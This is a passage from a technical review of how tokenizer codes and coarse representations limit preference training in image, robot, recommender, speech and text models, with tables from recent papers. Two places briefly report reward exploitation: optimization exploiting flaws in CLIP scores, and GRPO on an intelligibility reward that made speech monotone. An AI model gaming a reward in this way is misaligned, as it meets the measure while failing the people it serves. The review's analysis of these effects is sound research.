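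Some of these gains were smaller drops from the untrained model's score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama scored 47.2 per cent before training. With the GRM reward model and a weak penalty, training on the original rewards reduced this to 39.5 per cent, while training on discretized rewards reduced it to 45.9. The claim that discretization never did significantly worse also depends on how variable the runs were. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, the average MATH score was 51.6 per cent with the original rewards and 33.4 with discretized ones. One of the three discretized runs answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the actual question, which made the standard deviation so large that the drop didn't count as significant. All these results come from one base model and one algorithm, and the researchers warn that discretization could slow learning and lower a model's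 peak ability.

### Small codes and exploitable scores

Coarse outputs may also make it harder for an optimizer to exploit a reward model. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) used a tokenizer called TiTok, which encodes an image as 32 tokens from a codebook of 4,096 entries, or 384 bits in total. They adjusted the code of an existing image step by step, without training a policy, to raise its score from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a caption. CLIP acts as the reward model here, although it was trained on captioned images rather than preferences.

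The table compares this with other representations. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better. SigLIP is a second caption-matching network, which the optimization did not use.

| Representation | FID | CLIP score | SigLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 discrete tokens | 15.1 | 0.39 | 2.53 |
| Same tokenizer, skipping the quantizer | 17.1 | 0.43 | 3.05 |
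| 32 continuous tokens | 33.2 | 0.46 | 3.05 |
| Two-dimensional grid of discrete tokens | 34.3 | 0.44 | 2.42 |

The continuous tokens reached a higher CLIP score than the 32 discrete ones, but the images were less realistic, as one would expect if the optimizer were exploiting flaws in CLIP. Adjusting pixels directly produced a more extreme version of this pattern, with a CLIP score of 0.59 and an FID of 262. Lao Beyer and colleagues suggest that the quantizer acts as a safeguard. However, the continuous images also had higher SigLIP scores than the discrete ones, so part of their higher CLIP score probably reflected a real improvement in how well they matched their captions.

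Discrete tokens alone aren't enough to produce realistic images. The grid of discrete tokens, which uses many more tokens than TiTok's 32, produced the least realistic images in the table. Among TiTok tokenizers, FID worsened from 15.1 with 384 bits to 22.3 with 1,664 bits, though their encoders and decoders also differed in size, which may explain part of the change.

### Codes that are easier to predict

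Image generators usually learn by predicting the codes of real images, and fine codes make this difficult. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Entropy Cliff*, point out that identifying one of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes only 20.3 bits. Two tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries can carry 28 bits. In their data, 96.6 per cent of images began with a pair of tokens that no other image shared, so the generator had only one example of what followed each of those pairs. Its predictions for positions 3 to 16 had an average entropy of 13.5 bits, barely below the 14 bits of a random choice from the codebook.

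The tokenizer has only two possible entries at the first of its 256 positions, and the number rises to 16,384 by the last. The table compares different ways of increasing this number, all with a 115-million-parameter generator. Guidance is a common sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the requested category.

| Codebook size | Bits per image | FID, reconstructed | FID, generated | FID, generated with guidance |
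|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 throughout | 3,584 | 2.26 | 27.98 | 6.43 |
| 8,192 throughout | 3,328 | 2.36 | 18.16 | 5.87 |
| Steady growth | 3,209 | 2.42 | 14.70 | 5.32 |
| Slow early growth | about 2,900 | 2.77 | 14.80 | 4.79 |
| Slower early growth | about 2,700 | 2.89 | 16.19 | 5.14 |

Every reduction in bits made reconstructions worse, but generated images improved until the code became too small. How the bits were distributed also mattered. The code with 8,192 entries throughout and the code with steady growth have nearly the same number of bits and reconstruct images about equally well, but the generator produced clearly better images with steady growth.

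Small early codebooks also led the encoder to put more information about an image's category in the first positions. Using the encoder's features from the first ten positions, a simple classifier identified the category of 43.8 per cent of images with slow early growth and 27.1 per cent with the constant codebook of 16,384. A policy might then learn broad preferences, such as which subject to show, by adjusting only a few tokens. Zheng and colleagues didn't train on feedback, so this is speculation. With slow early growth, increasing the generator's size to 684 million parameters while keeping the same codes improved the FID from 14.80 to 6.82 (lower is better).

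It is even possible to make codes more predictable without changing the tokenizer. Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, kept LlamaGen's encoder, codebook and decoder, and changed only how the system chooses a code for each training image. Very different codes can decode to almost the same picture. When the researchers ran two searches for codes that reconstructed images well, the results were equally accurate but agreed on only 55 per cent of tokens. Their method, RecaP, chooses the code k that minimises

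reconstruction loss + (λ/n) · (−log₂ p(k))

where n is the number of tokens, p(k) is the probability that an existing generator assigns to the code, and λ sets the importance of predictability. They then trained new generators on the chosen codes. The table gives results for 100 ImageNet categories. "Bits per token" measures how hard the new generator found the codes of unseen images to predict.

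| Choice of code | Bits per token | FID against training images | FID against held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest vectors | 12.22 | 12.05 | 16.57 |
| RecaP, λ = 0 | 12.66 | 11.54 | 16.41 |
| RecaP, λ = 0.01 | 12.09 | 10.90 | 15.97 |
| RecaP, λ = 0.03 | 11.35 | 11.36 | 16.55 |

Putting a small weight on predictability improved the images. Tripling the weight made the tokens much easier to predict but made the images worse, and on held-out images it erased almost all of the gain over the ordinary method.

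Some of the benefit may be faster learning rather than a better final result. On the full ImageNet dataset, RecaP reduced FID against training images from 6.90 to 5.77 after 100 passes through the data. After 300 passes, RecaP still had the better FID against training images, but FID against held-out images was nearly equal (6.09 with RecaP and 6.03 without). Kubaty and colleagues kept the codebook the same size throughout, so their results support removing arbitrary variation between codes but do not show that a smaller codebook would help.

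### Robot actions

Robots need action codes precise enough for the task, but more precision may not help. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 learned tokenizers for robot actions by training the same kind of policy on each to imitate demonstrations. Most experiments encoded a chunk of eight movements as eight tokens with 128 possible values each, or 56 bits in total.

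Tokenizers with a large reconstruction error always led to poor performance, but a small error didn't always lead to good performance. Among tokenizers that used forms of residual quantization, the less accurate ones tended to produce more successful robots, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.50 on three simulated tasks. The precision required also depended on the task. Adding noise to the movements of a continuous policy soon lowered its success on two tasks, while a third, Lift, tolerated much larger errors.

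One reason is that a tokenizer can separate actions that are practically the same. Suppose demonstrators in nearly identical situations move an arm either 4.9 or 5.1 centimetres, and the boundary between two codes is at 5. The demonstrations then have different codes, and the policy can't tell from what it observes which one to predict. Chen and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the policy's average prediction loss:

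loss ≥ H(C | O)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the code C given the observation O. If the two codes are equally common, this entropy is one bit, and training cannot remove it. Placing the tokenizer's boundary elsewhere would eliminate it without affecting the robot's performance.

The training method, ProAct, makes two changes. It balances how quickly the encoder learns different features of an action, which is meant to keep similar actions on the same side of a boundary. It also replaces some tokens with nearby ones and trains the decoder to recover the original action, so that a policy's mistakes do less harm. The balancing reduced the policy's prediction loss by 10 to 12 per cent but increased reconstruction error by about 7 per cent.

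Despite this loss of fidelity, balancing alone raised average success on Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks, from 65.4 to 73.8 per cent. Replacing tokens alone raised it to 72.0 per cent, and doing both raised it to 74.5 per cent. On a real robot arm, all five tokenizers tested improved on both tasks, by an average of 36.7 percentage points. One tokenizer's successes at stacking blocks rose from 1 to 19 out of 30 attempts. Some simulated results did not improve, and one tokenizer's success on two-armed tasks fell from 48 to 23 per cent. The robots learned by imitation, and Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

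### Starting coarse and refining

A coarse representation might be most useful at the beginning of training, when a policy still has the most to learn. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, turns this into a rule for agents that merge similar states and actions. It uses a bound on how far the agent's estimates of value are from the truth:

error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

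The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error bounds how much the simplification can distort values. These two errors resemble the learning limit and the representation limit, respectively.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the learning error is 2 and the abstraction error is 0.2. The bound is then 22. A perfectly detailed representation would reduce it only to 20, even if the extra detail made learning no harder. Halving the learning error would reduce it to 12. The rule is therefore to refine the coarse representation only once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

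Rosas tested the rule on small simulated tasks. The agent reached near-optimal performance at an intermediate level of detail in Four Rooms and in a task where it must fetch a key to open a door. It kept about 32 per cent of the original combinations of states and actions in the first task and 13 per cent in the second, by an information-based measure. In a taxi task, the coarsest representations lost too much detail, and performance improved only once the agent used considerably finer ones. These tasks were small enough to list every state, and the method used each task's rewards and rules to determine which differences mattered. A developer training a model on human preferences doesn't have that information at the start.

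Image generators can use a similar sequence within a single output. DisCon, introduced in *Rethinking Discrete Tokens* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first generates a discrete code for an image's broad structure, then uses it to predict continuous tokens that supply the detail. It achieved an FID of 1.38, compared with 1.48 for the discrete generator that supplied its codes and 1.55 for the best earlier generator that predicted continuous tokens in a similar way. However, the coarse stage isn't essential, since LightningDiT, a diffusion model using the same continuous tokenizer, scored 1.35 without one. In preference training, a system like DisCon would also need feedback for its second stage, because training only the choice of codes wouldn't teach that stage which fine details people prefer.

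### When the gain outweighs the loss

A coarse code removes wanted differences along with unwanted ones. The median split, for example, made reward models correctly identify more ties but lowered their discriminative ability by about 30 percentage points. These lost differences are easier to restore in a reward than in a tokenizer. A developer who finds that clustering has hidden a real preference can return to the original scores, while restoring a detail that the tokenizer discards generally means training a new tokenizer and teaching the policy to use it.

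Coarsening a representation is worthwhile if it reduces the learning limit by more than it increases the representation limit. A simple calculation shows how this depends on the amount of feedback. Suppose a reward model has to learn how much listeners like each voice speed between 0 and 1, and their average rating rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. Individual ratings are noisy, with a variance of 1. The model divides the range into K equal intervals and stores the average rating for each. Merging the speeds within an interval causes a mean squared error of 1/(12K²). With n ratings in total, each average is based on n/K of them, so noise adds about K/n:

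error = 1/(12K²) + K/n

The error is smallest when K is the cube root of n/6.

| Intervals | Error with 6,000 ratings | Error with 6,000,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0212 | 0.0208 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.00084 |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.000025 |

With 6,000 ratings, ten intervals are best, and a model with a hundred intervals does almost as badly as one with two. With 6 million ratings, a hundred intervals are best. So a coarse representation that helps when feedback is scarce can become the main source of error as feedback accumulates.

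The calculation exaggerates the benefit of merging because it assumes that ratings in one interval give no information about the next. A neural network that has learned that similar speeds have similar value can average out noise across neighbouring speeds while keeping them distinct. Merging helps more when the model can't easily share information this way, as can happen with codebooks. Two nearly identical image patches may have unrelated index numbers, and the policy then has to learn from data that they are interchangeable.

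Merging helps least with preferences that are easy to learn but depend on fine detail, such as wanting the dose on a medicine packet to be legible. A code that blurs the digits would barely reduce the feedback needed to learn this preference, and would make it impossible to satisfy.

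## Evidence from recommender systems and speech models

In generative recommendation, a tokenizer turns each item's title and description into a short code, often called a semantic ID. A model reads the codes of the items a customer has already chosen and generates the code of the next one. Items with the same code get the same score, as the collision argument predicts. Because an online shop's catalogue is finite, researchers can count how many products share a code and check whether customers treat those products alike. Purchases and clicks are only indirect evidence of preference, but companies collect them in large numbers.

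Speech is harder to study this way because two recordings rarely have identical codes. Researchers instead test whether the code changes with the tone of voice, or whether a classifier can still recognise an emotion from the code.

### Items that share a code

Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation*, counted items that shared a code in three categories of Amazon products and a set of local businesses on Yelp. Each code had four positions with 256 possible entries per position, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The largest dataset had 47,593 items, so random codes would produce less than one matching pair on average. With two common tokenizers, between 8.52 and 30.52 per cent of items shared their code with at least one other item, depending on the dataset and tokenizer.

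These tokenizers leave most codes empty because they put items with similar descriptions close together. This is partly deliberate, since a recommender can then apply what it learns about one printer to another. But it also merges items that customers have good reason to distinguish. One group on Yelp had 65 members, all with the title "Starbucks" and the description "Food, Coffee & Tea", at different addresses. The tokenizers received only names and categories, so even a larger codebook could not have separated these cafés. Someone looking for coffee nearby would care more about the address than about the name or category.

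A collision rate of 30 per cent prevents the model from learning far fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons. The dataset with the highest rate, of industrial and scientific products, has 4,344 items and therefore about 9.4 million pairs. No code in it belongs to more than 26 items, so at most 0.2 per cent of the pairs share a code. The model can still learn that a customer would rather have a printer than a microscope, but not which of two printers with the same code they would prefer.

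### What the collisions cost

Researchers usually give a recommender full credit if the codes it generates include the one for the customer's next item. This overstates its accuracy when several items share that code, because the code doesn't determine which of them to show. Zhang and colleagues replace each code with the items it stands for and give credit according to the chance of showing the right one.

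In their example, a system generates five codes, and the customer's next item has the fourth. The first three codes belong to one item each, while the fourth belongs to three items. Those three take positions 4, 5 and 6 in an arbitrary order. If the system shows five items, it has room for two of the three, so the credit is

items from the group that fit ÷ items in the group = 2/3

The conventional measure gives a credit of 1.

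The table shows how much this matters for the industrial and scientific products. A hit means the right code or item was among the top ten. All figures are percentages. LETTER and QuaSID are tokenizers that also use data on which items the same customers choose.

| Tokenizer | Items sharing a code | Hits by code | Hits by item | Hits by item, unique codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK-Means | 30.52 | 13.30 | 6.54 | 8.12 |
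| RQ-VAE | 20.42 | 11.47 | 6.65 | 8.00 |
| LETTER | 1.24 | 8.04 | 7.67 | 7.91 |
| QuaSID | 5.41 | 7.68 | 7.49 | 7.89 |

RK-Means has the highest hit rate when hits are counted by code and the lowest when they are counted by item. Its code-level rate is 103.36 per cent higher than its item-level rate, the largest gap in the study. The same reversal occurred with phone accessories and beauty products, so a developer who relied on the conventional code-level rate would have picked RK-Means, the tokenizer that merged the most items.

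For the last column, Zhang and colleagues gave every item its own code, changing only the last of the four entries for as few items as possible, and retrained the recommender. The hit rate of RK-Means rose from 6.54 to 8.12 per cent, which suggests that shared codes had stopped the model from learning some distinctions that customers make. The four tokenizers' hit rates also ended up within a quarter of a percentage point of one another, a difference that could easily be chance variation between training runs.

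Unique codes recovered only part of the accuracy apparently lost to collisions. If the original RK-Means system had always picked the right item within a shared code, its item-level rate would have matched its code-level rate of 13.30 per cent. Unique codes closed about 23 per cent of the gap between those two rates here, and 56 per cent of the corresponding gap for phone accessories. These figures are rough, because retraining also changes which codes the model predicts. The remaining gap may be a learning limit, if the data contained too few purchases to show which of two similar products a customer would choose. Some of those choices may also have been unrelated to the customer's history.

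Unique codes do not guarantee good recommendations either. MQL4GRec, a tokenizer designed to avoid collisions, had a hit rate of 6.06 per cent on the same products, lower than that of any of the four tokenizers in the table, all of which produced collisions.

### Collisions and badly calibrated scores

Collisions, where items share a code, can occur even when there are far more possible codes than items. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a recommender for a music service with tens of millions of users and tracks. Each code has three positions with 32,000 possible entries each. This allows about 3 × 10¹³ codes, or at least 300,000 per track, but some tracks still share a code.

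The system also has a problem unrelated to collisions, which comes from generating codes by beam search. Beam search builds each code one entry at a time and keeps only the most probable partial codes. An early mistake carries through to the end, so the probability of a complete code can be a poor guide to whether the listener wants the track. Gryphon therefore uses beam search only to find 2,048 candidate codes. It then scores every track that has one of those codes with a separate network, which has learned something about each track.

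The table compares three ways of ranking the same candidates. Recall@1000 is the share of cases where the listener's actual next track, or its code, ranked in the top 1,000.

| Ranked by | What counts as correct | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Right code | 0.8404 |
| Beam search | Right track | 0.8209 |
| Track scorer | Right track | 0.8552 |

Counting tracks instead of codes lowers recall by 1.95 percentage points, because tracks that share a code take up extra places in the top 1,000. The track scorer then raises recall by 3.43 points. Separating tracks that share a code can account for at most 1.95 of those points, because even a perfect choice within each of the top 1,000 codes would raise recall only to 0.8404. At least 1.48 points, or 43 per cent of the gain, must therefore come from tracks whose codes beam search had ranked too low. These codes were already distinct and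 needed better scores, so the original shortfall was partly a learning limit.

Tikhonovich and colleagues also tested a system that added an extra entry to make every code unique. It reached 0.8343, but worked best with much smaller codebooks of 1,024 entries, so comparing it with Gryphon doesn't isolate the effect of collisions. The system would also need more and more of the extra entries as new tracks arrived.

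In a seven-day live test, Gryphon replaced more than 15 separate programs for finding candidate tracks. Total listening time didn't change significantly, but users left 1.3 per cent fewer tracks unfinished. Because the test compared two entire systems, it can't show whether listeners would have noticed the collisions.

### Harmful and harmless collisions

A collision, where two items get the same code, is harmless if the items are duplicate listings of the same phone case. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Treating Collisions Equally*, tried to remove only the harmful collisions. Their tokenizer, QuaSID, trains with a penalty that pushes items apart when their codes match in all or nearly all positions. The penalty doesn't apply when the same item appears twice in a training batch, or to pairs that the tokenizer is learning to place together because the same customers choose both.

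On Amazon beauty products, the right item was among the top five 2.77 per cent of the time with QuaSID, compared with 2.63 per cent when the penalty applied to every pair and 2.54 per cent with no penalty. For toys, the corresponding rates were 2.66, 2.64 and 2.61 per cent, so the choice of which pairs to penalize barely mattered.

Treating collisions between items with the same customers as harmless assumes that nobody would prefer one item to the other. Buying both items doesn't show this. People who buy a phone often buy a case, but they wouldn't accept the case in place of the phone.

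The number of collisions is a poor guide to how much they distort the hit rate. On the industrial and scientific products, LETTER had far fewer colliding items than QuaSID, but collisions inflated its hit rate by 4.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for QuaSID. This is probably because the collision rate counts each item once, while the hit rate depends on how often customers choose it, so one collision between two bestsellers can affect the hit rate more than dozens among products that hardly anyone buys.

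Customers' behaviour can reveal differences that descriptions leave out. Zhang and colleagues mapped items by which other items people chose around the same time, and found that some groups of items with almost identical text were spread out on the map. They plotted only the groups with the most similar text, so the map doesn't show how common this is. There was stronger evidence on Yelp, where the text consists only of names and categories. Adding the same behavioural data to the tokenizer's input there raised the hit rate of RK-Means from 3.47 to 5.66 per cent. Both versions had unique codes, so the gain came from better-organised codes rather than fewer collisions.

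QuaSID also increased completed orders in a five-day test on Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. At the stage that selects candidates, orders rose by 1.09 per cent overall and by 6.42 per cent for new videos with fewer than 100 views. The tokenizer had gained both behavioural data and the collision penalty, and the test didn't separate their effects.

### What speech tokens keep

Many speech models use tokens from a network, such as HuBERT, that has learned from unlabelled recordings. A clustering algorithm groups the network's internal features, and the tokenizer records which cluster is nearest, typically 50 times a second. These tokens preserve words well, but researchers disagree about how much prosody they preserve.

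Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, altered the pitch or loudness of recordings and measured how many tokens changed. When they used HuBERT's tenth layer, raising the pitch of a single word by 15 per cent changed 5.9 per cent of its tokens with 100 clusters and 9.4 per cent with 2,000. Forming the clusters from emotional speech instead of neutral reading increased these figures to 7.1 and 11.0 per cent.

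Making the whole recording louder changed almost no tokens in three of the four networks tested. These networks adjust for overall volume before processing the sound, so they respond mainly to contrasts within an utterance. A language model that received only these tokens could detect a stressed word but would have little chance of learning a preference about overall volume. More tokens changed in the fourth network, emotion2vec, whose training includes a measure of the emotion in the whole utterance.

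This method is better at detecting what a code loses than what it keeps. If two inputs produce identical tokens, the difference between them is lost, but if some tokens change, the change may still be too erratic for a model to learn what it means.

Sanders, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentation-Variant Codebooks for Preservation of Paralinguistic and Prosodic Information*, tested whether differences in speaking style survive in a usable form. They trained a network to rebuild expressive speech from HuBERT's features and used a classifier to identify the speaking style. They compared ordinary tokens with a system that has separate codebooks for short frames, speech sounds, words and whole utterances. This system averages the features over each segment before quantizing them, so that slow changes in tone aren't lost among the rapid changes between sounds.

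| Input to the decoder | Style identified correctly (%) | Words transcribed wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording, no decoding | 88.42 | 12.88 |
| Continuous features | 74.72 | 13.43 |
| One codebook, 500 entries | 24.53 | 20.72 |
| One codebook, 2,000 entries | 31.63 | 18.57 |
| Four codebooks, 500 entries each | 41.22 | 17.46 |

Quantization caused most of the loss of style. Quadrupling the size of the single codebook recovered about 7 percentage points. The four smaller codebooks recovered about 17 while using slightly fewer bits per second than the 2,000-entry codebook, but they were still 33 points behind the continuous features.

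The losses also varied between kinds of expression. In a separate test, a simple classifier recognised anger almost as well from the four codebooks as from continuous features, with scores of 0.61 and 0.66 out of 1. For emphasis on individual words, the scores were 0.31 and 0.70. A model might therefore be able to learn a preference for less angry speech from these codes but not a preference about which word to stress, although a more powerful classifier might extract more information from the same codes.

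A different training objective can preserve more prosody without extra bits. Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Tokenizer*, started with tokens from the WavLM network and trained them for both transcription and sound reconstruction. The vocabulary stayed at 2,000 and the rate at 50 tokens per second. Emotion recognition accuracy rose from 41.7 to 51.7 per cent, while transcription errors on clear recordings rose only from 4.3 to 4.6 per cent. However, a language model trained on the new tokens scored lower on a test of sensitivity to consistent emotion in speech (67.5 instead of 80.5). The tokens contained more information about emotion, but the model apparently didn't learn to use it for this task.

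Some commercial tokenizers are trained to recognise emotion. *PilotTTS* (2026) reuses the tokenizer of an earlier speech system, CosyVoice 3. That tokenizer was trained to transcribe words, recognise emotions and analyse speakers. But keeping more of the sound can make transcription less accurate. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer with 32,768 entries that its developers trained first to transcribe speech and then also to reconstruct the audio. The second stage raised the transcription error rate on a set of English recordings from 7.5 to 10.4 per cent.

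### Preference training with an unchanged tokenizer

If a model's speech sounds flat, the codes may be unable to express a livelier delivery, or the model may not be generating the codes that would produce one. Preference training can distinguish these explanations if the tokenizer stays the same and the decoder receives only the codes, because any improvement must then use sounds that the codes could already express.

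Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, worked with a model of this kind, a Korean version of Llasa that generates 50 tokens a second from a single codebook of 65,536 entries. They first trained it with GRPO, rewarding speech that an automatic system could transcribe easily. The share of wrongly transcribed characters fell from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent, but the voice became almost monotone.

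Listeners preferred the model as it was before GRPO. In 596 comparisons by 27 people, its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, fell from 1150.1 before GRPO to 753.7 after it. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that listeners would prefer the original about 91 per cent of the time. The codes were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the monotone delivery. The reward measured intelligibility but not prosody, and the policy learned to sacrifice prosody for intelligibility.

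Shin and colleagues then trained the original model with DPO on human judgements of prosody. They collected 200 new comparisons in each of three rounds, and the model's ratings after each round were 1096.5, 1190.1 and 1064.2. Only the second-round model beat the original, by 40 points, which corresponds to winning about 56 per cent of comparisons. With so few votes spread across nine systems, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment is much better evidence that a bad reward can flatten speech than that a few hundred comparisons can make it livelier.

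Later work produced much larger gains. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-TTS, a model that imitates a voice from a short sample. The model tended to copy the sample's delivery too, so a flat sample led to flat speech even when the text called for excitement. They used the version with 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries each, which produces 12.5 sets of tokens per second. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, a small network decodes these tokens directly into sound, so all the expression has to pass through them.

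Training began with DPO, using recordings from a more expressive Google model as the preferred examples and recordings from Qwen3-TTS itself as the rejected ones. Another AI model checked that each preference was justified. The next stage used a method similar to GRPO, with rewards for suitable prosody, sound quality, intelligibility and similarity to the speaker. In the last stage, the model learned to speak from a flat speech sample as it would from an expressive one.

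On a benchmark that uses an AI judge, the score for emotion rose from 18.5 to 81.2, and the score for features such as laughter and sighs rose from 38.4 to 73.9. In a test on one speaker, removing the prosody reward from the middle stage lowered the emotion score from 92.3 to 62.9. The feedback therefore made a large difference with the same codes, so much of the original flatness came from what the model had learned rather than from what the codes could represent.

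Human ratings changed less than the AI judge's, perhaps because the judge rewarded the same qualities that the trained model had learned from an AI model. The average human rating rose from 3.45 to 3.95 for prosody and from 3.40 to 3.75 for expressiveness, but fell from 4.15 to 4.00 for naturalness. But when both models imitated the same flat sample, listeners preferred the trained model 67 per cent of the time and the original 26 per cent.

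The trained model also sounded less like the person it was imitating. An automatic measure of speaker similarity in English fell from 0.72 to 0.59, and listeners' ratings fell too. The codes are probably not responsible, because when the tokenizer encodes and decodes real recordings, the similarity to the original speaker is 0.95, although that figure comes from a different test.

The codes differ greatly in size, so these successes are consistent with the losses that Sanders and colleagues found. The figures below are upper limits, calculated from the number of tokens and entries.

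| Tokenizer | Entries per codebook | Tokens per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT clusters | 2,000 | 50 | 548 |
| Llasa | 65,536 | 50 | 800 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2,048 | 200 | 2,200 |

Qwen3-TTS's codes can carry about four times as many bits per second as the HuBERT tokens, and its developers trained them to reconstruct sound. Its results show that using a discrete code doesn't necessarily make a voice flat, but the same training might achieve much less with the tokens that Sanders and colleagues tested.

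### Rewards computed before any sound exists

Turning tokens into sound takes time, and methods like GRPO need many samples for each request. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) skip this step in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* by scoring the tokens directly. Their system has a language model that chooses tokens, a renderer that produces a detailed description of the sound, and a final network that turns this description into audio. GRPO updates only the language model, and the other two parts do not run during this training.

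The rewards depend on whether a speech recogniser can read the right words directly from the tokens, the length is plausible, the outputs are varied enough, and pauses come at sensible times. If the tokens don't encode whether a voice is breathy, this stage can't teach the language model to make it more or less breathy.

The developers partly accounted for this. They initially left out requests for particular speaking styles and dialects, because the basic rewards didn't measure them, and later added a reward for producing the right dialect. Xiang and colleagues also found that reducing transcription errors made speech less natural and expressive, much as Shin and colleagues had.

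The tokens carry at most 198 bits per second, less than a tenth of the rate of Qwen3-TTS's tokens. But they don't set a fixed limit on the sound, because the renderer works from the language model's hidden states instead of the tokens. The hidden states can carry details of tone that the tokens omit, so the same tokens can produce different sounds. Training on token rewards alters the hidden states as well as the choice of tokens, so it may also change the sound in ways the rewards don't measure.

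A later stage trains the renderer on finished audio while the language model stays fixed. Its rewards are automatic measures of similarity to the speaker, intelligibility and predicted sound quality, not judgements by listeners. This feedback can affect details that never appear in the tokens.

The size of the code still made a difference. Xiang and colleagues compared several tokenizers by training a speech model on each and testing it in English.

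| Codebook entries | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Words transcribed wrongly (%) | Speaker similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,561 (CosyVoice 3) | 25 | 317 | 2.57 | 73.60 |
| 6,561 | 12.5 | 159 | 3.21 | 61.64 |
| 19,683 | 12.5 | 178 | 2.56 | 77.58 |
| 59,049 | 12.5 | 198 | 2.37 | 77.49 |

Tripling the smallest codebook at 12.5 tokens per second raised speaker similarity by 16 percentage points, but tripling it again made no difference. The two larger codes preserved speaker identity better than CosyVoice 3's did, with just over half as many bits. Their broader training objectives may explain part of this advantage.

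Listeners preferred the finished system to its predecessor in 44.8 per cent of comparisons on following instructions about emotion, speed and style, and preferred the predecessor in 30.9 per cent. The new system had a different tokenizer and several new training stages, so these comparisons don't show how much the token-based rewards contributed.

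## Whether the limit applies to language models that write text

Image and speech tokenizers lose detail at the nearest-vector step, which text tokenizers don't have. A text tokenizer only cuts a string into pieces, and if its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, it can represent any string.

Write e(s) for the tokens of a string s, and d for the operation that joins tokens together. Then

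d(e(s)) = s for every string s

Collisions are impossible because joining a sequence of tokens produces only one string, so two different strings cannot have the same tokens. No output is unreachable either, because the sequence e(s) always produces s. Several sequences may spell the same string, such as "unable" and "un" followed by "able", but this does not reduce the set of strings the model can produce. The argument fails for tokenizers that alter the text before splitting it, for example by lowercasing it, or that replace rare characters with an "unknown" symbol.

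A model could still give two prompts the same internal representation after the tokenizer has kept them apart. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested for this by comparing models' hidden states at the last token of different prompts. In billions to trillions of comparisons, no two prompts shared a hidden state. Any limit on text models therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the best-known candidate is the output layer.

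### The softmax bottleneck

A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. It also has a vector w of the same length for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The score of token v is w_v·h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = e^(w_v·h) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(w·h) over all tokens. Taking logarithms gives

log p(v) = w_v·h − log Z

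These log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context (the preceding text) and a column for each token. The scores alone form a table of rank at most D, so every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows. Subtracting log Z shifts each row by a constant, which adds at most one to the rank. The log-probabilities therefore have rank at most D + 1, however large the vocabulary. If the ideal table has a higher rank, the model can't match it exactly. Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. D is usually much smaller than V. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, for example, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained models with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

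Suppose a model has D = 2 and a vocabulary of four names, with the vectors (1, 0) for Ann, (0, 1) for Ben, (−1, 0) for Cat and (0, −1) for Dan. A hidden state (a, b) gives them the scores a, b, −a and −b. Ann's and Cat's scores always add up to zero, as do Ben's and Dan's, so

p(Ann) · p(Cat) = p(Ben) · p(Dan)

If a user asks for a random choice between Ann and Cat, each should have a probability of one half. But the model can give them equal probabilities only when a = 0, and then neither can have more than a quarter. Moving the vectors only changes which pairs have this problem. Two names can share the top score only if the line between them is an edge of the shape that the four vectors form when plotted as points, and a quadrilateral has four edges while there are six pairs of names. With D = 3, the points can form a tetrahedron, which has an edge for each of the six pairs, and the model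 can express any probabilities for the four names.

A preference for one particular name is much easier to satisfy. The hidden state (t, 0) gives Ann a score of t, Ben and Dan 0, and Cat −t. As t grows, Ann's probability rises from a quarter to almost one. The same method works for any number of tokens spaced around a circle, and Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability as precisely as one wants. Using only two dimensions would be impractical, though, because with 49,152 tokens on a circle of radius one, t would have to exceed a hundred million before the top token led its neighbours by a single point. Trained models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to separate the tokens. A token whose vector lies inside the shape formed by the others can never be the most likely, but Godey and Artzi cite work by Grivas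 and colleagues that found such tokens to be rare in real models.

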